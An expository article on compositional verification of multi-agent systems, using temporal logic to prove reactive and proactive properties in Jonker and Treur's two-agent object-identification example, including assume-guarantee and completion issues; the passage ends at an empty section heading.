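# Proving that agents take the initiative and respond: compositional verification of multi-agent systems

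## Initiative, response and what it means to prove them

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, which are programs or machines that take in information, make decisions, and produce actions or messages. Examples include robots that share a warehouse and software assistants that exchange messages on behalf of their users. To verify a system is to prove that it meets a stated requirement in every possible run, including runs that nobody thought to test. Compositional verification involves proving properties of each agent separately, then deriving the property of the whole system from those results and a description of how the agents connect. Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur introduced this kind of analysis for multi-agent systems in 1997, with particular attention to the difference between agents that act only when something happens and agents that take the initiative.

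An agent's environment is everything outside it that can affect it, including other agents. Its interface consists of the inputs and outputs through which others can observe it, and the rest of the agent is hidden.

### Responding and taking the initiative

*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) uses the word "agent" for a computer system with four properties. Autonomy means that the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes. Proactiveness means that it also pursues goals "by taking the initiative".

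One of their opening scenarios shows how closely related the last two properties can be. A digital assistant sees an email accepting its user's paper for a conference, alerts the user, and then looks into travel arrangements. The search for travel arrangements is an initiative relative to the user, who didn't ask for it, but a response relative to the email. Whether an act counts as proactive therefore depends on which events one treats as possible triggers, and one has to choose those events before starting a proof.

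A good agent needs both properties, but they are in tension. *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter by Wooldridge, points out that any ordinary computer procedure is goal-directed, since it delivers a certain result if certain conditions hold. But the procedure works only if those conditions stay true while it runs and its goal stays worth reaching, and neither is safe to assume when several agents can change the same environment. Systems that only respond are also easy to build. Balancing the two properties is hard, which Wooldridge illustrates with two managers. One stays fixed on a project long after it has lost its point, and the other keeps switching between projects and finishes none. The first breaks a requirement of the form "when the project loses its point, stop", and the second breaks one of the form "finish something".

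### Traces and the language of time

Both requirements concern what happens over time, so a proof needs a trace, the exact sequence of states or events in one run. In Wooldridge's version, the environment begins in a state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and so on without end. The same action may lead to different states. A thermostat that switches on the heating will usually warm the room, but may not if somebody has left the door open. One agent in one environment can therefore produce many traces.

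A property is a set of acceptable traces. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) say that a system has a property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. If a run stops, they extend its trace by repeating the last state forever, so that one theory covers both finite and infinite runs.

Temporal logic describes such sets with a few operators:

- *Always* p (written G p) means that p holds now and at every later point. At a safe crossing, it is always the case that at most one of the two roads has a green light.
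- *Eventually* p (F p) means that p holds now or at some later point. A letter that reaches its address eventually arrives, however long it takes.
- *Next* p (X p) means that p holds at the very next point. If each point is a day and today is Monday, then next it is Tuesday.

The operators can be combined, so that "always eventually p" means that p happens infinitely often, as when a town's bins are emptied again and again without end. "Eventually always p" means that p becomes true at some point and stays true.

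### The two basic forms

With these operators the two kinds of requirement become short formulas. A reactive property has the form

always (event → eventually response)

and a proactive property has the form

eventually act

with no triggering event in it. Take a greenhouse controller and a weather service, each of them an agent. "Whenever a question arrives, the service eventually sends a forecast" is reactive. "The controller eventually asks for a forecast" is proactive.

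The formulas require less than they may appear to. Manna and Pnueli class "eventually act" as a guarantee formula, which ensures that something happens at least once, but not that it happens again. A controller that asks for a forecast only once satisfies it. If the controller should keep asking, the requirement must be "always eventually act". The reactive form covers every occurrence of the event, but one response can count for several occurrences. If questions arrive at steps 3, 5 and 8 and the service sends a single forecast at step 9, that forecast counts as the response to all three. A designer who wants one answer per question has to label the questions and require an answer for each label.

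Neither formula records why an agent acted. "Eventually act" holds on a trace in which the controller asked for a forecast only because a gardener told it to. The property is proactive because it must hold on every trace, including those in which no gardener ever appears. Whoever models the environment must therefore allow such traces, because if the modelled gardener always gives the order eventually, a controller with no initiative will satisfy the property.

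An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a trace in which the event never occurs satisfies the reactive property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this point about properties of the form "any occurrence of one event leads to another", which hold on an execution in which neither event happens. Suppose that the greenhouse controller, too, answers every question and never asks one. Then neither agent ever sends a message, and both meet their reactive requirements even though no forecast reaches the greenhouse. For a forecast to reach it, at least one agent has to act without being asked.

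Manna and Pnueli describe a similar trap in a classic problem of concurrent programming, where two processes must never both be in their critical sections (code that only one process may execute at a time). If the specification requires only this, a program in which neither process ever enters its critical section satisfies it. The specification must also require that each process that requests entry eventually enters.

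The opposite fault is responding without being asked. A weather service that sends a forecast at every step satisfies the reactive formula even if it never reads a question. A precedence property, which Manna and Pnueli also discuss, rules this out by allowing a response only if a request came before it.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Waiting can never prove that a promise to do something "eventually" has been broken, because it might still be kept later. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates this with a traffic light that stays red. The driver in front of it cannot tell whether the light is broken or just slow. But if two crossing roads have green lights at the same time, anyone who sees them knows at once that something has gone wrong.

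Alpern and Schneider defined this contrast exactly. A property is a *safety* property if every trace that violates it has a finite opening part by the end of which the bad thing has happened and no continuation can put it right. A property is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so the good thing always remains possible. The actual system need not produce that continuation. For example, a traffic light with a burnt-out controller will never turn green, but any finite sequence of red states can be continued with a green one.

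Both basic forms are liveness properties by this definition. Any finite sequence in which the agent has not acted can be extended with a state in which it acts, which satisfies "eventually act". Any finite sequence with unanswered events can be extended with the response and no further events, which satisfies the reactive property.

A deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property, because a finite part of a run can then show that it has failed. "The service answers every question within five steps" fails for good if a question arrives at step 12 and no answer has come by step 17. "The controller asks for a forecast by step 10" fails for good at step 10 if the controller has not asked by then. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has "many characteristics of safety", and traced this to the fact that time keeps moving. The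 progress of time matters when a model measures time with a clock instead of counting steps. If each step can take half as long as the one before, a run can contain infinitely many steps before the deadline, and then no finite part of it shows the deadline missed. Henzinger therefore defined safety and liveness relative to conditions such as the progress of time.

A deadline is also a stronger requirement than "eventually". A service that answers its first question after one step, its second after two, and its hundredth after a hundred satisfies "eventually", but its delay grows past any fixed limit. Many people who write "eventually" in a specification would not accept such a service.

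Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs. To prove a safety property, one usually shows that some condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that measures the distance to the good event and cannot shrink forever. If the weather service takes questions from the front of a queue and new ones join at the back, the number of questions ahead of a given one falls with each answer and cannot fall below zero. That question is therefore answered eventually, provided that the service never stops answering. Many requirements need both kinds of argument. "Stay in the waiting room until the doctor calls" combines a safety property (no leaving before the call) with a liveness property (the call does come). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness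 property.

### Other meanings of "reactive"

The word "reactive" has two further senses, both used in work on verification. David Harel and Amir Pnueli called any system that continually interacts with its surroundings a reactive system. Manna and Pnueli follow that usage, and contrast reactive systems, such as operating systems and programs that control industrial plants, with programs that compute a result and stop. In this sense, a greenhouse controller that takes the initiative is also a reactive system.

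In robotics and control, "reactive" often means memoryless. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, define reactive architectures as those that select an action from the current input only. Wooldridge's "purely reactive" agents are of this kind, and the standard example is a thermostat.

Memorylessness describes how an agent works internally, while a reactive property is a requirement on its traces, and neither implies the other. A household robot without memory may hear the doorbell when it can't open the door because it is carrying a tray. If the bell has stopped by the time it puts the tray down, nothing in its current input triggers it to open the door, so it fails the requirement to respond to the bell. Another memoryless robot satisfies a proactive property by following a rule to sweep the corridor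 when it is quiet. From here on, "reactive" refers to the requirement that a response follow an event, except in discussions of reactive systems or memoryless control.

### Why proofs come in parts

The direct way to verify several agents is to treat them as one large system and examine every state it can reach. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents has k states, the system has up to kⁿ joint states, since any state of one agent can coincide with any state of the others. Ten agents with ten states each have up to ten billion joint states, whereas examining each agent separately involves only a hundred states in total.

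A program that checks a million joint states a second would take just under three hours for the ten agents, more than a day for eleven, and about 32 years for fifteen. Researchers call this growth state explosion. The figures are upper limits, because some combinations never arise and good tools avoid checking many of the rest, but the growth with each added agent makes the direct method impractical for large systems.

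Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur, in *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic*, say that the purpose of compositional proof is to manage this complexity. In their method, the verifier states a component's properties only in terms of its interface. The verifier then looks for properties of the component's parts that would guarantee the property of the whole, and uses the description of how the parts connect to prove that they do. Each property assumed of a part must then be proved one level further down, until the proof reaches components that have no parts.

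The simplest rule for putting two proofs together runs in one direction:

1. Agent A guarantees P unaided, whatever its environment does.
2. Agent B guarantees Q in any environment where P holds.
3. Therefore A and B, connected, guarantee Q.

Any trace of the connected pair, seen through A's interface, is one that A could produce in some environment, so P holds on it. P also holds on the same trace seen through B's interface, so Q holds too. This argument doesn't require listing the joint states.

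In the greenhouse, P is "the controller eventually sends a question" and Q is "the weather service eventually sends a forecast". The service has the reactive property that whenever a question arrives, it eventually sends a forecast. Suppose that whatever the controller sends arrives one step later. Then a question arrives and the service eventually sends a forecast, so Q holds. The proof needs P, the controller's proactive property, because if no question arrived, the service could satisfy its reactive property without sending anything. The deadlines add up, so if the controller asks by step 10, the message takes one step and the service answers within five steps, the service sends a forecast by step 16.

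The proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises hold. If the network loses messages, the greenhouse can get no forecast even though both agents behave exactly as their separate proofs require. If the controller sends its query only after a forecast has arrived, it no longer guarantees P on its own, so the rule does not apply. Such mutual dependence between the agents needs a further argument.

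Dividing the proof also helps when somebody replaces a part. A new weather service requires a new proof of line 2 but not of line 1. Biggar and colleagues proved a comparable result for a single memoryless controller, where exchanging one module for another has no wider effects than changing a single action, so an engineer can check the change locally.

An assumption may also concern the physical world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) separates the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions from the control system that carries them out. It verifies only the decision-making part and assumes that a separate analysis has established what the actions bring about. This guarantees that the agent always tries to achieve its goals as well as its beliefs and abilities allow, but it does not guarantee the external effects. For example, a vehicle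 that wrongly believes the road is clear may crash even if its decision was correct given that belief.

There are three common ways to check such properties. In a proof by hand, a person derives the property from the specification step by step, and the proof can cover systems of any size if the argument is general enough. In model checking, a program searches all the states that a model can reach and reports either that the property holds or a trace that violates it. In runtime monitoring, a program checks the property on an actual run, so the result does not cover other runs. All three take the agents' behaviour as given. Finding a joint strategy for agents that each see only part of the situation is a separate and often much harder problem. Deadlines matter most in runtime monitoring, because a monitor can report a missed deadline as soon as it passes, but if an agent only has to answer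 "eventually", the monitor can never report a violation, however long the question goes unanswered.

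## Two agents that must share observations to identify an object

In Jonker and Treur's example, two agents look at the same object, agent A only from below and agent B only from the side. If A sees a circle and B sees a square, the object is a cylinder. Neither agent can conclude this alone, since a sphere, for example, also looks like a circle from below. Each agent can look at the object, ask the other what it sees, and answer the other's questions. An agent that has both views can identify the object, but whether either agent gets both depends on which agents look and ask without being prompted.

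Jonker and Treur presented the example at a symposium in Bad Malente, Germany, held from 8 to 12 September 1997 according to *COMPOS 1997*, an entry in the dblp computer science bibliography. The proceedings came out in 1998, and a 42-page journal version, *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, followed in 2002. Jonker and Treur wrote their proofs by hand, as mathematicians do. Engelfriet and colleagues restated them in temporal logic, using the case in which A is proactive and B is reactive, and the formulas below follow their version.

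### The design

The example uses a design method called DESIRE (DEsign and Specification of Interacting REasoning components), described in *Compositional Specification of a Reusable Co-operative Agent Model* (Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2000). The designer divides a system into components, which may contain further components, and specifies what information can enter and leave each one, how information passes between them, and what controls when they run. Separately, the designer defines the vocabulary and reasoning rules and assigns them to components. The specification is formal enough for software to turn it into a working prototype. It also lists every connection between components, which gives a proof an exact starting point.

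The example has three levels. At the top level there is only the system S, and the only thing visible is what S outputs about the object. One level down, S consists of agent A, agent B and the external world, EW. The world is a component like the others: orders to observe something go in, and results come out. At the lowest level, each agent consists of four parts:

- *Own process control* (OPC) determines the agent's characteristics, including whether it is proactive or reactive.
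- *World interaction management* (WIM) orders observations and interprets their results.
- *Agent interaction management* (AIM) prepares messages to the other agent and interprets the messages that come back.
- *Object classification* (OC) works out what the object is.

A.WIM is the WIM part of agent A, and the other parts are named the same way. Only OC is specific to this task. The other three come from a generic agent model that designers can reuse. The version Brazier and colleagues describe has two more parts, which store information about other agents and about the world, but this example omits them.

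### How an observation and a request travel

An agent observes by asking yes-or-no questions about shapes. To find out whether the object looks like a circle from below, A outputs `to_be_observed(view(A, circle))`. At the world's input this becomes `to_be_observed_by(view(A, circle), A)`, which adds the name of the requesting agent. The world outputs `observation_result_for(view(A, circle), pos, A)`, where `pos` means yes and `neg` means no. The result reaches A as `observation_result(view(A, circle), pos)`. Inside A, WIM interprets it and passes it to OC, which stores the plain fact `view(A, circle)`.

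To send B a request, A outputs `to_be_communicated_to(request, view(B, square), pos, B)`, and B receives `communicated_by(request, view(B, square), pos, A)`. B's AIM passes the request to B's WIM, which initiates an observation. Once B has the result, it sends A a message of the same form, with the label `world_info` in place of `request`. A's AIM interprets that message and passes the content to OC.

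The specification gives every connection between A, B and the world a delay of one step. If each component also takes one step to react, a successful run looks like this:

| Step | What appears |
|---|---|
| 0 | A outputs an order to look from below and a request for B's view |
| 1 | The order reaches the world, and the request reaches B |
| 2 | The world outputs "circle: yes" for A, and B outputs an order to look from the side |
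| 3 | A has its own result, and B's order reaches the world |
| 4 | The world outputs "square: yes" for B |
| 5 | B has its result |
| 6 | B outputs a message with the result for A |
| 7 | A has the message |
| 8 | A outputs "cylinder" |
| 9 | S outputs "cylinder" |

### What a component knows

Until step 3, A does not know whether the object looks like a circle from below. This is different from knowing that it doesn't, and the logic has to distinguish the two. Suppose the only facts that matter are whether the object looks like a circle from below and whether it looks like a square from the side. Each can be true or false, which gives four possible situations. At first A cannot rule out any of them. After A's own observation, two remain, which agree about the circle and differ about the square, and B's answer rules out one of those.

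In general, the information at a component's input is a set of situations, namely those it leaves open. The component knows a statement there if the statement is true in all of them. Each component has one such set for its input, one for its internal state and one for its output, and the sets can change at every step of the trace. For a statement φ, the notation is:

- `CinA φ` means that A knows φ at its input.
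- `CintA φ` means that A knows φ internally.
- `CoutA φ` means that A knows φ at its output, so that other components can receive it.

φ is unknown at A's output if neither `CoutA φ` nor `CoutA ¬φ` holds (¬ means "not"). Engelfriet and colleagues contrast this with Concurrent METATEM, an agent programming language in which anything not true in a state counts as false. That convention would not work for this example, because a system that never produced any output would count as having concluded, from the first step, that the object is not a cylinder.

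A property of A may use only `CinA` and `CoutA`, not what A knows internally or what any other component knows. This restricts what one can prove about A on its own.

### The method in three steps

Jonker and Treur's method has three procedures. One, already described, derives a component's properties from those of its parts and from how they connect. Another verifies primitive components, which have no parts, by checking them directly, for example by examining their reasoning rules. The last organises the whole proof, working down from the properties wanted of the complete system until only primitive components remain.

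In the example, the verifier first derives the success of S from properties of A, B and the world, then derives A's properties from those of OPC, WIM, AIM and OC, and does the same for B. At each level, the verifier needs only the properties of the parts one level down.

### From the system's success to the agents

The requirement on the whole system is that it reaches a conclusion. For each type of object, `ot`, it must eventually output either that the object is of that type or that it isn't (the sign ∨ means "or"):

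```
F CoutS object_type(ot) ∨ F CoutS ¬object_type(ot)
```

For a cylinder, S should eventually output yes to "cylinder" and no to "sphere". But the formula doesn't require the answers to be correct. A system that answered no to every type for every object would also satisfy it. Excluding wrong answers would require a separate safety property, that S never outputs a false statement about the object. Proving that property would require a world that returns correct results.

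S succeeds if either agent supplies the conclusion. With A as the proactive agent, the proof follows A's branch. It needs two properties there: A eventually reaches a conclusion ("conclusion successfulness"), and A's conclusion gets through to the output of S ("effective interaction from A to S"). In the formula for the connection, the operator Y means "at the previous step", and the arrow means "if ... then":

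```
Conclusion successfulness:   F CoutA object_type(ot) ∨ F CoutA ¬object_type(ot)
Effective interaction:       Y CoutA object_type(ot) → CoutS object_type(ot)
```

The same connection carries negative conclusions. Formulas with an arrow, here and below, apply at every step of the trace.

A reaches a conclusion if it gets all the information it needs and then uses it. A few abbreviations make this easier to write. Let `answer(r, pos)` and `answer(r, neg)` stand for B's message that its view does or does not show shape r, at either end of the connection. Let `own(r)` mean that A has the result of its own observation for shape r, whether yes or no, and let `told(r)` mean that A has B's answer for shape r:

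```
own(r)  =  CinA observation_result(view(A, r), pos)
           ∨ CinA observation_result(view(A, r), neg)
told(r) =  CinA answer(r, pos) ∨ CinA answer(r, neg)
```

"Information saturation" is the property that A eventually has everything. Engelfriet and colleagues name it in their proof tree without printing its formula, but in their notation it would be F (own(r) ∧ told(r) for every shape r), where ∧ means "and". "Conclusion pro-activeness" is the property that A then draws a conclusion:

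```
(own(r) ∧ told(r) for every shape r)
    → F CoutA object_type(ot) ∨ F CoutA ¬object_type(ot)
```

Conclusion pro-activeness has the form of a reactive property, where the event is the arrival of complete information. It still counts as proactive here because A doesn't wait for anyone to ask what the object is.

Information saturation in turn depends on A eventually having its own results, F own(r), and eventually having B's answers, F told(r). These two properties don't guarantee saturation, because A might not have both at the same time. In the run above, A has its own result at step 3 and B's answer at step 7. If the circle disappeared from A's input at step 4, both properties would hold, but A would never have the two views together. DESIRE prevents this with default persistence, which keeps information until something changes or withdraws it. Engelfriet and colleagues report that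 the success properties follow from the specification once they add this assumption.

Persistence suits an object that stays the same. If someone replaced the cylinder with a cube between steps 3 and 4, A would combine the old circle with the new square and report a cylinder that is no longer there. S would still count as successful under the formula. DESIRE also withdraws conclusions whose grounds no longer hold, but that would help only after A had looked again.

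To get its own results, A has to order the observations, and the orders have to work. The order is A's initiative, "observation pro-activeness", and its formula has no condition at all:

```
F CoutA to_be_observed(view(A, r))
```

That the order works ("observation effectiveness") follows from a chain of three properties. The order reaches the world, the world eventually produces a result, and the result reaches A:

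```
Y CoutA to_be_observed(view(A, r))
    → CinEW to_be_observed_by(view(A, r), A)

CinEW to_be_observed_by(view(A, r), A)
    → F CoutEW observation_result_for(view(A, r), pos, A)
      ∨ F CoutEW observation_result_for(view(A, r), neg, A)

Y CoutEW observation_result_for(view(A, r), sign, A)
    → CinA observation_result(view(A, r), sign)
```

The middle formula is "reactive observation results provision" by the world. The other two describe effective interaction from A to EW and from EW to A, where `sign` is `pos` or `neg`.

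B's answers reach A by a similar chain, with B in the place of the world. It starts from "request pro-activeness", which again has no condition, and continues with the connection to B, B's "reactive information provision", and the connection back. Here `ask(r)` stands for A's request about shape r, again at either end of the connection:

```
F CoutA ask(r)

Y CoutA ask(r) → CinB ask(r)

CinB ask(r) → F CoutB answer(r, pos) ∨ F CoutB answer(r, neg)

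Y CoutB answer(r, sign) → CinA answer(r, sign)
```

The success of S along A's branch therefore depends on ten properties: three kinds of pro-activeness in A, one reactive property each for B and the world, and the correct working of five connections. The connections deliver everything after exactly one step. This is part of the design here, though it would be a strong assumption on a real network.

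### Inside agent A

One level down, the proof has to show where A's initiative comes from. The properties of A's parts are:

```
OPC:  F CoutA.OPC pro-active
WIM:  CinA.WIM pro-active → F CoutA.WIM to_be_observed(view(A, r))
AIM:  CinA.AIM pro-active → F CoutA.AIM ask(r)
```

Only the property of OPC, that it eventually outputs the fact `pro-active`, is unconditional. WIM responds to this fact by ordering an observation, and AIM responds by preparing a request. So what looks like initiative from outside A is, inside it, WIM and AIM responding to a fact that the designer built into OPC.

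The argument also needs two connections that carry `pro-active` from OPC, one to WIM and one to AIM. Neither appears in the extract of A's specification that Engelfriet and colleagues print, but the generic agent model of Brazier and colleagues has both.

To prove that A draws a conclusion, the verifier follows the two views through WIM and AIM to OC. OC is primitive, so the proof ends with its rules, one of which is:

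if view(A, circle) and view(B, square) then object_type(cylinder)

The proof needs OC to eventually answer yes or no for every type once it has full information about the views, and this rule alone doesn't ensure that. If both agents see a circle, the rule doesn't apply, and nothing follows about whether the object is a cylinder. OC also needs rules for negative conclusions, and its rules together must settle every type for every combination of views. This can be checked by going through the combinations, without reasoning about time.

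Proofs written by hand can contain small errors at this level of detail. One printed formula, for the connection that carries A's own observation from WIM to OC, turns `view(A, r)` into `view(B, r)`. Read literally, it would make OC store the circle that A saw as something B had seen, and the cylinder rule could never apply. This is plainly a misprint, since OC stores the observation unchanged in the accompanying text, but a program checking the proof would have stopped at this formula.

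Engelfriet and colleagues named tools for building such proofs as future work. In *Verifying Interlevel Relations within Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), Sharpanskykh and Treur later used model checking to verify the relations between properties at different levels. In *Automated analysis of compositional multi-agent systems* (2010), they proposed creating a simpler, lower-level specification of the basic steps of the system's processes, because specifications of behaviour over time can be too complex to analyse automatically as they stand.

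### Whether B can keep its guarantee alone

B's reactive property is that whenever A's request arrives, B eventually answers. B has to look at the object before it can answer, and it gets a result only if the world responds to its order, but the formula for B includes no condition about the world.

This matters because, when proving a property of a component with parts, the method lets the verifier use only the properties of those parts and the specification of how they connect. B's parts are its own OPC, WIM, AIM and OC. The world is not one of them, so the verifier cannot use the world's reactive property at this point in the proof.

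Engelfriet and colleagues give properties only for the parts of A, but B has a similar architecture, so one can test its guarantee against a run in which the world never responds to B. B's AIM receives A's request and passes it to WIM, which sends out an order for an observation. B receives nothing more. Every part of B has worked correctly, but B never sends an answer, so the published guarantee doesn't follow from parts that work this way. It would follow if B's parts sent an answer without waiting for the result. An agent that answered "yes" to every request without observing anything would satisfy the formula, since the formula doesn't require the answer to be true.

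The repair is to add the missing condition: whenever B orders an observation, a result eventually reaches B.

```
G ( CoutB to_be_observed(view(B, r))
      → F (CinB observation_result(view(B, r), pos)
           ∨ CinB observation_result(view(B, r), neg)) )
```

The condition mentions only B's own input and output, so the method allows it in a property of B. If the condition holds, B's parts can guarantee an answer to every request. The condition must then be proved at the level above. This is possible because the specification connects B to the world in both directions, and the world's reactive property covers orders from either agent. The reasoning is not circular, because the world responds to an order from B whether or not B answers A.

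The success of S is therefore as secure as before, but it depends on seven connections instead of five. The difference would matter if somebody reused B elsewhere, and Engelfriet and colleagues count the reuse of proofs among the method's main advantages. A designer who relied on the printed guarantee might put B into a system where observations sometimes fail and still expect an answer to every request.

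A proof about the whole system at once would have avoided this difficulty, because the specification of the world would have been available throughout. *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, another paper in the 1998 proceedings, objects to deducing a system's properties from those of its processes. Here the extra work is one condition and two connections, and it reveals something that B's user needs to know.

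### The 64 configurations

A fully proactive A and a reactive B are only one possible pair. Jonker and Treur let each agent be proactive or reactive independently in observation, communication and reasoning. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of agent, and 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. Engelfriet and colleagues report that the verification covered all 64 pairs, but they don't say how many succeed.

The division into levels saves work here. An agent's behaviour at its interface depends on its own three traits and its input, so a verifier can prove the properties of each of the eight kinds of agent once and use them for both A and B. The verifier has to consider the pairs only at the level of the whole system. Much of the proof inside an agent can also be reused for other kinds, because the properties of WIM and AIM begin with "if `pro-active`" and hold whether or not OPC outputs that fact. The printed formulas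 use a single fact for all of A's initiative, so covering the mixed cases would take a separate fact for each trait.

Suppose that neither agent observes or asks anything unless prompted. Then in one possible run, nothing ever appears at any input or output. The world satisfies its reactive property because it receives no orders, and each agent satisfies its own because it receives no requests. The connections work because they have nothing to carry. Even conclusion pro-activeness holds, because neither agent ever has the complete information that would oblige it to conclude something. Yet S never outputs anything about the object, so it is not successful, and success therefore cannot be proved from these properties.

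Reasoning proactively therefore makes no difference if neither agent observes or asks. Each agent can reason proactively or reactively, so the silent run rules out success in four of the 64 configurations. This number follows from the formulas, but Engelfriet and colleagues do not report it.

Other outcomes follow in the same way, but they depend on what the traits mean exactly. Assume that a proactive communicator sends requests but doesn't volunteer what it has seen, that a reactive observer looks when the other agent asks for its view, and that both agents draw conclusions without being asked. For the cylinder, the formulas then give these results, which are again derived here and not reported by Engelfriet and colleagues:

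| What A does unprompted | What B does unprompted | Views A ends up with | Views B ends up with | Conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and asks | Nothing | Circle and square | Square | Yes |
| Nothing | Nothing | None | None | No |
| Looks | Asks | Circle | Circle | No |
| Asks | Asks | Circle and square | Circle and square | Yes |

When A looks and B asks, the system fails even though each agent takes one initiative. B asks for A's view and learns about the circle, but nobody asks B for the side view and B doesn't look unprompted. As a result, both agents have the same half of the information.

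When both agents ask, neither has to look on its own initiative, because A's request makes B look from the side and B's request makes A look from below. Each agent keeps its own result as well as sending it, so both end up with the circle and the square. Success therefore does not always require observation pro-activeness, although the proof for a proactive A and a reactive B relies on it. The table would change again if the agents could also volunteer what they had seen, because an agent that looks and reports without being asked would give the other agent half of what it needs.

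## When proofs of the parts prove the whole

Jonker and Treur's verifier proves level by level that the object-identification system succeeds, without ever combining all the specifications to check that success follows from them. Such a proof can be wrong if one component's proof assumes that a fact stays unchanged while another component changes it. It can also be wrong if two components each guarantee something only on the condition that the other keeps its guarantee, because both could then break their guarantees without violating their specifications.

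### Compositional and global provability

Engelfriet and colleagues translated the specification into one set of formulas per component, the component's theory. The theory T_D of a component D contains D's own rules and, if D has parts, the connections that carry information to, from and between them. P_D is the set of properties to prove about D. Engelfriet and colleagues then define two kinds of provability:

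- The properties are *compositionally provable* if, for every component D with parts, P_D follows from T_D and the properties of D's direct parts. For a primitive component, P_D must follow from T_D alone.
- The properties are *globally provable* if, for every component D, P_D follows from T*_D, which contains T_D and the theories of all components below D.

A compositional proof about agent A uses A's theory and the properties of its four parts, while a global proof uses the theories of A and all four parts. Verifiers want the global result because the theories describe the actual system, but the compositional proof is easier to find.

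Write T ⊢ W if every formula in W follows from T. Compositional provability implies global provability if this relation meets two conditions. It must be reflexive, so that a set of formulas entails everything it contains. It must also be transitive, so that if T ⊢ U and U ⊢ W, then T ⊢ W. The proof works upwards from the primitive components:

1. If D is primitive, T*_D is the same as T_D, so T*_D ⊢ P_D.
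2. If D has parts, suppose that T*_C ⊢ P_C for each direct part C. T*_D contains T*_C, so T*_D ⊢ T*_C by reflexivity, and therefore T*_D ⊢ P_C by transitivity.
3. T*_D also contains T_D, so it entails T_D together with the properties of all the direct parts. By compositional provability, these entail P_D. Transitivity then gives T*_D ⊢ P_D.

The hierarchy is finite, so the argument eventually reaches the whole system. Classical logic meets both conditions.

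### Facts that stay true by default

Any relation that meets both conditions is also monotonic, which means adding premises never removes a conclusion. If T ⊢ W and a larger set T′ contains T, then T′ ⊢ T by reflexivity, and T′ ⊢ W by transitivity.

DESIRE's default persistence is not monotonic. It lets a verifier conclude that a vent stays open simply because no rule closes it. If somebody adds such a rule, the conclusion no longer follows.

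Suppose a greenhouse system S contains a vent controller V. V's theory has one rule, which sets V's output to "open" at the start. S's theory has a rule that sets V's output to "closed" one step after a frost, and a connection that passes V's output to the gardener. Frost can come at any time.

Whoever verifies V finds no rule that closes the vent and concludes that V's output is always "open". Whoever verifies S uses this property, as the method allows, and concludes that the gardener will always see "open". But neither conclusion follows from the two theories together, because a frost closes the vent. The verifier of S could even "prove" that there will never be a frost, since a frost would close the vent and contradict the property concluded for V.

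The repair is to write persistence out as formulas, so that classical logic can handle it. Engelfriet and colleagues call this temporal completion and model it on Clark's completion, a similar step in logic programming. For each fact L at a given input or output, the completed formula is:

```
L is known now
    ↔  a rule that makes L known applies
       or ( L was known at the previous step
            and no rule that makes L false applies
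            and no rule that makes L unknown applies )
```

Completing the theories of V and S together gives the right result, which is that the vent is open now if the starting rule applies, or if it was open at the previous step and there was no frost then. Completing V's theory alone leaves out the frost, because V has no rule about it. Under the resulting formula, the vent is open now if the starting rule applies or if it was open at the previous step, which is the same mistake as earlier.

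Completing each theory separately is therefore safe only if all the rules for a fact are in one component. Engelfriet and colleagues state this condition for the rules that make a fact known. But the completed formula also refers to the rules that make the fact false or unknown, so these must be in the same component too. The proof fails for the vent because its rule for "open" and its rule for "closed" are in different theories.

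In the object-identification system, only the theory of S determines what reaches A's input, and only A's own theory determines what A outputs. Engelfriet and colleagues report that all DESIRE specifications meet their condition. When all the rules that determine a given input or output belong to one theory, as they do here, completing the theories one by one has the same effect as completing them all at once, and a compositional proof in classical logic is again also a global proof.

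Completion makes everything persist, including conclusions that are no longer supported. If an agent concludes from two circles that the object is a sphere, and one of the circles is later withdrawn, the conclusion "sphere" remains. The designer has to add a rule that makes "sphere" unknown in that case.

### Two processes that copy each other

Agent B's guarantee depends on the world's, but not vice versa. If two components' guarantees depend on each other, the proof one level up has "M if N" and "N if M". In ordinary logic, these don't prove M and N, because both statements hold when M and N are both false.

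Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, examine this problem with two very small processes. One has the output c and repeatedly sets it to the current value of d. The other has the output d and repeatedly sets it to the current value of c. Both outputs start at 0. Taken separately, the processes satisfy two pairs of guarantees (the second pair on the understanding that a 1 stays long enough for the other process to copy it):

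- c is always 0 if d is always 0, and d is always 0 if c is always 0.
- c is eventually 1 if d is eventually 1, and d is eventually 1 if c is eventually 1.

When the processes run together, both outputs stay at 0 forever. So "both are always 0" is true and "both are eventually 1" is false, although the arguments for them have the same form. *A Logical View of Composition* calls such reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular" and notes that it is unsound in general.

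The two cases differ in whether there is a first step at which a guarantee fails. Suppose one of the outputs changes from 0, and consider the first step where this happens. Both outputs were 0 until then, so the process that made the change broke its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own. Neither process is allowed to do that, so both outputs stay at 0. In the other case, a process that never outputs 1 breaks its guarantee at no particular step, so there is no first failure to rule out. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

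*Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a version in which the waiting is explicit. One process waits until y is 1 before setting x to 1, and the other waits until x is 1 before setting y to 1, so both wait forever. The object-identification system fails in the same way when neither agent looks or asks unless prompted.

### Guarantees that last one step longer

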